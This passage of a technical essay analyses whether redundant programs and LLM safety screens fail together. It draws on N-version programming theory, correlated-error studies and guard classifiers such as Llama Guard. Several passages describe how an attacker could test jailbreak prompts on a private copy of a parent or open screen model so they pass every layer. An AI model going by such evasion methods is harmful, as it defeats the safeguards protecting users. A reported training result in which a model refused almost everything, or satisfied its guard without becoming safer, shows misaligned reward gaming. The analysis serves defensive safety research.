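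The critics also cited a newer study of their own, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which would have made the programs more alike.

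The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, largely because of a later experiment led by NASA. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the researchers, including Kelly, also rejected independence. The critics had a better case that the development process affects how much failures overlap. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training and a stable specification greatly reduced the number of coincident failures.

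Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics thought. They concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this particular problem, and said explicitly that N-version programming might still work.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Some inputs are harder than others, and that alone is enough to make failures coincide. Eckhardt and Lee had already proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for a task. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input *x*. If 30% of the programs would get *x* wrong, θ(*x*) is 0.3.

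Now draw two programs independently. On a given input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because the first draw has no effect on the second. Averaging over the inputs that users send gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. E[θ] is the probability that a single program fails, so E[θ]² is the probability that two programs both fail, assuming independence. The variance is the error in that estimate. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard.

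Suppose that θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. Then

E[θ] = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.01098

E[θ]² ≈ 0.00012

E[θ²] = 0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0050

The two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, about 41 times the independent estimate (a coincident-failure ratio of 41), even though neither programmer influenced the other. The ratio is high because about 91% of each program's failures fall on the hard inputs. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to about 46%.

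A second program is still worth having in this example. If the system needs only one of the two to be right, it fails on 0.5% of inputs instead of 1.1%.

The formula gives an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair can do much better than average, as programs 8 and 24 did, or much worse, as programs 8 and 20 did. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin, where two heads in two tosses don't show that the coin is biased. Engineers can use the formula to understand why they should expect overlap, but not to calculate the overlap between the two programs they have.

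### Programs written in deliberately different ways

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for the other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the result for a program written with method A and another written with method B:

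P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that a different 2% of inputs is hard for each method, with no overlap, and the other numbers stay as before. Each program still fails on 1.1% of inputs, but both fail on only about 0.002%, roughly a sixth of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

Nobody can count on a negative correlation in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the 1986 data. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Choosing the most different method can also make a pair of programs less safe. If method B fails much more often than method A, two A programs may be safer than one of each, even though the mixed pair's failures are less correlated.

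### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. It used five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. These programs then ran on a million random inputs.

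Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 possible pairs among those 21 programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the 21 all failed on the same set of inputs.

Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

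The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, triangles of this kind are inputs with a high θ. Changing the language or the agent made little difference to which inputs were hard.

In July, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Among the rest, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures on ordinary inputs than expected by chance, and 72% did so on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed values.

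They calculated the overlap expected by chance as if every test within a group were equally hard, so some of this overlap must come from differences in difficulty. They reduced the problem by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately, but ordinary inputs also vary in difficulty. But the model that wrote the programs also mattered, since two programs from the same model shared more failures than two from different models. Changing the prompt had almost no effect.

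### Redundancy helped anyway

Failures overlapped in all these experiments, but combining programs still improved reliability on average. In the 1986 data, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that reliability varied widely around these averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

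The benefit extends beyond student programmers. Littlewood and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment in which professionals built a system to commercial standards, with a second program to back up the first. The backup masked about 70% of the failures the first program would have had alone.

With the coding agents, three-way voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting is very good at overruling one bad program when the others mostly don't share its failures, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. About a quarter of the possible groups of three contained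 at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures.

Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would improve results if programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of that improvement, while groups of three from the same model achieved only 27%. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% for single programs to 90% when three programs voted and 91% when five did.

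No combination of models did better than the best model alone. The strongest pairing reached 97%, but GPT-OSS, one of its members, reached 98% by itself. In the other study, none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed, so a team that picked any one of them would have gained nothing from a vote. A team can't always tell in advance which component is best, which is one reason to use several. But spending money on improving the first component might do more good than adding a second or third.

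Most of the models in the July study were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

Almeida and colleagues tested an arrangement closer to a parent screen, in which a pair of programs fails only if both are wrong. They combined old submissions to an online programming contest with programs written by 14 language models. For two of their three problems, the table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program. In the "3n+1" problem, a program must find the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces. In "Factovisors", it must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another.

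| Pair | 3n+1: single programs fail once in 10,000 tests | Factovisors: single programs fail once in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 times | 212 times |
| Two language-model programs | 3,345 times | 119 times |
| One of each | 6,342 times | 407 times |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |

The mixed pairs did best on both problems, which is possible under Littlewood and Miller's formula. Programs written by people and by models tended to fail on different inputs. On about three-quarters of the 3n+1 tests, roughly 43% of the human programs failed, compared with 2.5% of those from commercial models. For some groups of programs on this problem, mixed pairs did better than they would have if the two programs had failed independently.

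The very large factors need caution because the team reached such low failure rates by removing the less reliable programs step by step, and a single remaining type of fault can then dominate the result. The three problems are also short puzzles whose solutions have been online for years, so the models may have seen some of those solutions in training.

### What carries over to a parent screen

Eckhardt and Lee, and Littlewood and Miller, all assumed that someone chooses or writes the two programs independently. That assumption fails for a parent and its derivative. Imagine that a developer trained many parents with different random starting weights, and that a company fine-tuned each one. Let θ_P(*x*) be the share of these parents that miss harmful prompt *x*, and θ_D(*x*) the share of derivatives that answer it. The joint failure rate, averaged over all these pairs, is then

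*J* = E[θ_P] E[θ_D] + Cov(θ_P, θ_D) + E[*C*(*x*)]

*C*(*x*) is the covariance, across training runs, between the parent's failure and its own derivative's failure on prompt *x*. It is zero for separate teams but will usually be positive for a parent and its derivative, because when a parent happens to fail on a prompt, its derivative tends to inherit that weakness.

The earlier example, with 2% of inputs hard, shows how much this extra term can matter:

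| Relationship between the two programs | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.012% of inputs |
| Separate teams wrote them | 0.50% |
| One is an exact copy of the other | 1.10% |

An exact copy offers no protection, since it repeats every mistake. A very lightly fine-tuned derivative would be close to the bottom row. More training moves the pair away from that row, in a direction that depends on the data. Harmless training data often add acquired failures, which the screen catches. A company can also lower *C*(*x*) on purpose, as Fang and colleagues' method does by teaching a derivative to refuse requests that its parent would answer. This deliberate training is the nearest equivalent to making two teams use different methods.

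The results for voting carry over even less directly, because with a parent screen either model can stop a harmful answer alone, without a vote. Littlewood and colleagues analyse the same arrangement in a nuclear plant, where two computers watch the reactor and either one can order a shutdown. Suppose 60% of separately written programs fail on a certain input. A majority vote among three of them fails 64.8% of the time, more often than a single program, while a pair that needs only one correct program fails 36% of the time. Unlike adding voters, adding a screen that only blocks can't increase the number of harmful answers.

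However, either model can also refuse a harmless prompt. If each wrongly refuses 1% of harmless prompts, the pair refuses between 1% and 2%. With a majority vote among three such models, two correct models could overrule a mistaken refusal, and the rate would fall to about 0.03% if their errors were independent. A company that cares a lot about false refusals might therefore prefer a vote, although it would have to run a third model and would let more harmful prompts through.

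The 1986 programs also show that the most reliable component isn't always the best backup. Suppose a system pairs program 8 with a second program and needs only one of them to be right. Program 20 failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which program 8 failed, so it would have prevented none of those failures. Program 22 failed on 9,656 inputs, about ten times as many as program 20 and the most of all 27 programs, but it shared only 36 of program 8's failures and would have prevented the other 287.

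Finally, nobody in these experiments chose test inputs to defeat a particular program, as an attacker would. In the example with 2% hard inputs, an attacker who sends only hard ones gets past both of two separately written programs 25% of the time, instead of 0.5%. If the attacker first tries the hard inputs on a private copy of the first program and sends only those that get past it, the rate rises to 50%, or to 100% if the second program is an exact copy of the first.

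## Does a screen from another model family fail on different prompts?

A company worried that its model has inherited its parent's weaknesses could screen prompts with a model from another family, such as a Qwen model for a derivative of Llama. This removes any overlap caused by copied weights, but some overlap remains because some prompts are hard for every model and developers train on much the same text. Unrelated models still fail on the same prompts far more often than they would by chance, both on factual questions and in a recent test that included harmful prompts. The screen's overall failure rate usually matters more than its model family.

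### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

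HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrong would pick the same option 33% of the time if they guessed at random. The average pair agreed on the wrong option 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

The team then estimated how much various similarities between two models added to this agreement. The last row of the table combines the effects of both models' accuracy.

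| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture added about 14 percentage points to how often two models agreed, but a typical pair that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more for agreement than a shared company did.

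Models from different companies may also share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim's team knew of no public link between them. The figure was 97% for two Llama models, one of which seems to have been built on a close relative of the other.

Accurate models may make the same errors partly because they already get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option. Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they would make up a growing share of the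 apparent errors as models improve.

Kim and colleagues' main measure, how often two models agree when both are wrong, can't be applied directly to screens. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a screen can fail on a harmful prompt only by letting it through, so two screens that both fail always agree. A company needs to know how often both screens fail on the same prompt, which this doesn't measure.

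Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts every question, including those that one or both models get right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. If the models put average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ on the correct option, and each question has *m* options, it is

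*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on ten-option questions would agree on 64.4% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.30. For yes-or-no verdicts from two equally accurate models, this similarity equals the correlation *r* used earlier.

Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the team doubts that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a company would use as a screen. A company that picks a more capable screen from another developer may therefore find that it fails less often but that its failures overlap more with those of the model it screens.

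A later study of commercial and open models found that a difference in developer bought little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

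9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, but on the 179 clearest, the full panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

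### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested something closer to screening, because their models gave yes-or-no verdicts and they counted how often two models were wrong together. They tested 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on five sets of true and false claims. Some claims concerned simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and others the content of a passage or the mood of a film review. A "false agreement" occurs when two models accept the same false claim, much as a screen and a derivative might both fail on the same harmful prompt.

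To compare families, the team used a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal state. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the model's average states on true and false claims. A logistic probe uses logistic regression to fit a dividing line between true and false claims.

| | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same family | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Error correlation, different families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
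| Both accept a false claim, same family | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| Both accept a false claim, different families | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the correlation for both types of probe. False agreement fell by about one percentage point for one type and rose by half a point for the other.

The comparison needs a correction because two of the families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the logistic probes gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The mass-mean probes still gave 9.8% and 8.9%, but that difference was no longer statistically clear when the team compared only models of similar size.

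The lower correlation reduced *J* so little because only one of the two parts of *J* depends on correlation. The other part, *p*₁*p*₂, depends only on how often each model fails. With the mass-mean probes and the two single-model families left out, *p*₁*p*₂ was about 5% for both kinds of pair. Mixing families reduced the part that depends on correlation from 4.9% to 3.8%.

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts 15% of false claims has almost the same effect. Across pairs in the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team that chose a pair by family alone would ignore most of what separates a good pair from a bad one.

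Gorbett and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared the mass-mean probes with the models' own written verdicts, adjusted so that both accepted the same number of claims. The probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from better accuracy, which cut *p*₁*p*₂ from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlated errors hardly changed. The second probe in a pair exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors by disagreeing with it.

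The team also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this must share an error. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

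A company could try something similar by asking a screen, in separate calls, whether a message is safe to answer and whether it is harmful. The check would miss any harmful message that the screen classifies as safe both times.

Training both probes in a pair on the same labelled examples may slightly inflate the correlation. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered it by 0.04 for logistic probes, barely changed it for mass-mean probes, and left false agreement unchanged.

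### Do the results hold for harmful prompts?

All these studies tested factual questions, claims or the meaning of sentences. Refusal might behave differently because it depends heavily on safety training, and developers have different policies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal behavior is fairly stable within a family and differs between families. On one test, Llama 2 models wrongly refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 models refused 8.6%, while the rate for Qwen models stayed low throughout. But two models with different average refusal rates can still fail on the same prompts.

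Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They sent 6,000 prompts, about half of them labelled malicious, to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and had a Gemini model judge the replies. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful answer from exactly one model and 18 from all seven. The models gave 1,535 harmful answers in total, an average of about three for each of the 509 prompts.

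The published rates also allow a check on one pair from different families. Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers to about 90 prompts and Llama 3.1 8B to about 102. If the models failed independently, both would fail on only about three prompts, even if all their failures were among the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious. They shared at least 18 failures, since 18 prompts drew harmful answers from every model. Their coincident-failure ratio was therefore at least 6.

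Much of this overlap probably occurs because some prompts are more difficult than others. Most of the prompts labelled malicious were prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions, and many of these may not lead any model to say anything harmful. The failures would then concentrate on a much smaller set of dangerous prompts, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The ratio could be lower on plainly harmful requests alone.

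Alotaibi and Ahmed also found a large effect of difficulty when they attacked safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Without the guard model, which blocked almost everything, 71% of the correlation between safeguards disappeared once they controlled for how readily the unprotected Vicuna answered each request. For Llama-2-7B-Chat the figure was 34%. Their safeguards used different mechanisms, so the experiment doesn't compare model families, but changing a screen's family wouldn't change how readily the unprotected model answers a request.

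Family still made some difference in Mishra and colleagues' results. Forty-three prompts drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and from no other model. A Llama or Qwen screen would probably have stopped many of these prompts, while another Gemma model would not.

The failure rates made a larger difference. Gemma 3 27B gave harmful answers to about 371 prompts, while Qwen 2.5 14B did so on only about 90. If Qwen had screened Gemma's prompts and blocked every one it wouldn't have answered harmfully itself, it would have stopped at least 281 of the 371, however much the two models' failures overlapped. Gemma 3 12B failed on about 306 prompts, so if used as the screen in the same way, it would have been certain to stop only 65.

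Adding more screens has a limit too, because 18 prompts got past all seven of these models and no combination of them would have stopped those prompts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied this limit with 67 models on knowledge, mathematics and programming questions. On open-ended questions, all the models failed at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates based on correlations between pairs of models suggested. A company that plans to use several screens should count the prompts that get past all of them, since measuring the screens two at a time can make the set look safer than it is.

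### What two models share besides weights

Ghanem lists six things that can make two AI systems fail together. Ghanem wrote the list for models that write, defend and attack software, but it also fits a screen and a deployed chatbot. The table gives examples for that case.

| Shared dependency | Example for a screen and a chatbot | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both learned from overlapping web text | Usually not |
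| Lineage | Both descend from the same weights or learned from the same larger model | Partly |
| Training procedure | Both had the same kind of safety training and passed the same tests | Yes, according to Ghanem |
| Tools and context | Both receive the same system prompt or retrieved documents | No |
| Method of checking | Both rely on patterns learned from data | No |
| Standard checked against | Both use their own sense of what is harmful instead of a written policy | No |

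Even the "yes" for training procedure looks optimistic, because vendors copy each other's methods. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models, which judge a chatbot's replies, from six families. The guards tended to treat wording typical of a refusal as a sign that a reply was harmless. This weakness was widespread, though stronger in some guards than in others.

The likely cause is that developers often use a safety-trained model to write the harmless replies to harmful prompts, and it usually refuses. In two training sets that the researchers checked, a reply to a harmful prompt that contained refusal wording was almost always labeled "unharmful". A company that replaced one of these guards with another vendor's could easily keep the same weakness.

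The company itself can change the last three rows of the table, whichever vendor it uses. If its chatbot can issue refunds, a fixed rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase would stop a customer from diverting a stranger's refund. The rule would work even if both models misread the request. But it covers only one kind of harm, and no fixed rule can catch every dangerous question.

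### Layered defences with shared weaknesses

Shared weaknesses can cancel most of the benefit of adding layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares its ten techniques, each failing 10% of the time, with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The ten together are far safer if they fail independently, but if they always fail together, the stack fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

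A small shared weakness is enough to remove the advantage. Suppose that each of the ten techniques still fails in 10% of situations, and that all ten fail in the same 1% for a common reason. The stack then fails at least 1% of the time, so it is no safer than the single technique, and adding an eleventh layer with the same weakness wouldn't bring the failure rate below 1%.

The paper then assesses which of seven alignment techniques are vulnerable to which of seven general problems. The three techniques that take the fewest resources to use with current models are training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The last two are vulnerable to the same six problems, and training on people's ratings is vulnerable to five of those six. One of the five is that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make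 a model behave badly in many other areas.

These reasoned judgements suggest that two developers with separate data could still build in the same weakness by using similar training methods. But they concern catastrophic risks from more capable systems, and the comparison wasn't tested experimentally, so we can't use them to predict how often two chatbots will answer the same harmful prompt.

Techniques with different aims can still work in similar ways. Goel and colleagues mention "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two work similarly.

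### An accurate relative or a weaker stranger?

In the earlier example, the derivative would answer 400 of 1,000 ordinary harmful prompts. The parent misses 50, and in the worst case the derivative answers all 50. The table compares this with three possible screens from another family, again with invented rates.

| Screen | Prompts it misses | Share of those the derivative answers | Harmful answers that reach users |
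|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, complete overlap | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Weaker stranger, independent failures | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Weaker stranger, some overlap | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| Equally accurate stranger, some overlap | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The weaker model from another family is a worse screen than the parent, even though its failures are independent of the derivative's and the parent's overlap with them completely. To do better than the parent, an independent model would have to miss fewer than 125 prompts. If the parent's failures overlap only partly with the derivative's, as in the table, it would have to miss fewer than about 83, and partial overlap is more realistic. A model from another family that is as accurate as the parent is clearly the better choice, provided it doesn't refuse many more harmless messages.

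A weaker screen from another model family is better than the parent against an attacker who has tested prompts on a private copy of the parent and kept only the 50 that it misses. The parent blocks none of these. If the other screen missed 15% of them, which is its miss rate on ordinary prompts, it would block about 42. It would probably block fewer, because some prompts are hard for every model and strong jailbreaks often transfer between families. But even if it missed 60%, it would still block 20.

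That advantage lasts only until the attacker finds out which model does the screening. If it is another open model, the attacker can download it too and keep only the prompts that get past both.

A company with enough computing power could run both screens and let either one block a message. If the screen from the other family missed between 15% and 60% of the 50 ordinary prompts that got past the parent, between 8 and 30 harmful answers would reach users instead of 50. The added screen would also wrongly refuse some harmless requests, and these might overlap little with the parent's false refusals, because families differ in which harmless requests they refuse.

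## Does a safety classifier built from the parent work better than the parent itself?

A company can train a copy of the parent to label prompts, or download a guard that someone else trained from it. Such a classifier usually applies a written safety policy better than its parent does, though the size of the gain depends on the test. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guards that OpenAI fine-tuned from them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for both on the same labelling tasks.

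| Model | Several policies at once | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (parent) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b (parent) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |

The first column is the strictest, because a model scores only if it labels a text correctly under every policy it was given. The other two use F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful (*P*) with the share of harmful texts that the model flags (*R*):

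F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model with an F1 of 80% could flag 80% of harmful texts and be right in 80% of its flags, or it could flag 90% of harmful texts and be right in 72% of its flags. The miss rate would be 20% in the first case and 10% in the second, so an F1 score alone does not determine *p*₁.

Both models in each pair were judging texts, so the comparison doesn't cover a screen that watches for the parent's refusals.

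A smaller study by Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, had less clear results. They asked Llama models whether each of 100 adversarial prompts was safe. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 33% as unsafe, while its base model flagged none and the chat version of that base model flagged 54%. But the test had no harmless prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Several of the test's categories, such as unverified software components, probably also fall outside the harms Llama Guard was trained to label.

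### Recognising harm without refusing

A chat model has to start a reply and commit to helping or refusing when it answers a prompt, but it only has to classify the request when it judges one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models have a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. The team's LessWrong summary of the same title places the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message and the refusal signal slightly later, at the template markers that follow it. This may be one reason why changing the template altered refusals so much in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

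The team then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They took harmless prompts, added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's internal state towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it towards refusal generally left the answer at "No".

The harmfulness signal survives some jailbreaks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, certain attacks lowered the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) found the same for one attack, but another suppressed both signals and made its prompts look much like harmless ones inside the model. A screen that asks the parent whether a prompt is harmful should therefore stop some, but not all, of the jailbreaks that get past the parent's refusals.

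Zhao and colleagues report that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of harm. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a clean chat model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and applied the same probe to the fine-tuned copy. Across six models, the probe still scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

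The probe's cut-off worked much less well after fine-tuning. Suppose harmful prompts score 8 to 10 before fine-tuning and harmless ones score 1 to 3, with the cut-off at 5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 6, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but they all fall below the cut-off. Something like this happened in the experiment, where the probe with its old cut-off was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 measurements. When the team reset the cut-off using only harmless prompts, accuracy on four of the models ranged from 45% to 97%.

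These probes probably detect vocabulary in part, and *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that good scores on familiar prompts can mislead for this reason. A simple classifier that only counted words ranked pairs correctly about 84% of the time. Three raw models with no refusal training also separated the same prompts almost as well as their chat versions did. The experiments that changed the model's answers are better evidence that it represents harm itself.

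### How a guard is made

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later safety classifiers. The team at Meta took opening prompts from a public set of conversations, had a Llama model write replies, some helpful and some refusing, and paid specialists to label the prompts and replies. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 500 steps on three-quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and replies.

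Each training example contains a list of banned categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot. The model's first word must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the category, such as criminal planning. An engineer can also block a message when the probability of "unsafe" as the first word passes a chosen level, and can adjust that level to trade misses against false alarms without retraining.

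To keep the model from memorising the categories, the team sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". A company can therefore edit the list when it deploys the guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further by reading the developer's own policy and reasoning about it before giving a verdict. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

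### Guards and their relatives

| Guard | Maker | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama 2 7B |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Raw Llama 3.1-8B |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | Raw Llama 3.2-1B |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Cut-down Llama 4 Scout |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 chat models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss |

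Developers often intend a safety classifier to be used with a related model. Meta designed *Llama-Guard-3-8B* to support Llama 3.1, according to its model card, and OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, on the outputs of GPT-5. A company that pairs a Llama derivative with Llama Guard, as Cisco did, is following Meta's suggestion.

A safety classifier from another vendor can still come from the same model family. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes the guard as a low-rank fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, so for anyone who has fine-tuned that chat model, the guard is a classifier built from the parent. Llama Guard 3 8B is less closely related because it was built from the pretrained model and never went through the chat model's refusal training.

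Two models can also share failures because one helped label the other's training data. Qwen (2025) trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen chat models voted on many of the labels, a Qwen base model wrote unsafe replies, and a larger Qwen3 model corrected errors. Any of these steps could pass a blind spot common to Qwen models on to Qwen3Guard, whatever weights it started from.

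Qwen also used the guard's verdicts to train a chat model, Qwen3-4B. When the guard's approval was the only goal, the model learned to refuse almost everything. When Qwen also rewarded helpfulness, the share of safe replies to difficult prompts rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, as measured by WildGuard. A second judge, a larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5% of the trained model's replies safe. Qwen didn't use its own guard as a judge because a model can learn to satisfy the guard without becoming safer. The same problem would make the guard a poor choice for screening this chatbot in deployment, because training has already penalised the failures the guard can detect, so many of those that remain are probably ones it misses.

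### Ten guards on known and unseen prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 for the test. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. Seven of the ten guards scored below 64.7%, the accuracy a guard would get by blocking every prompt.

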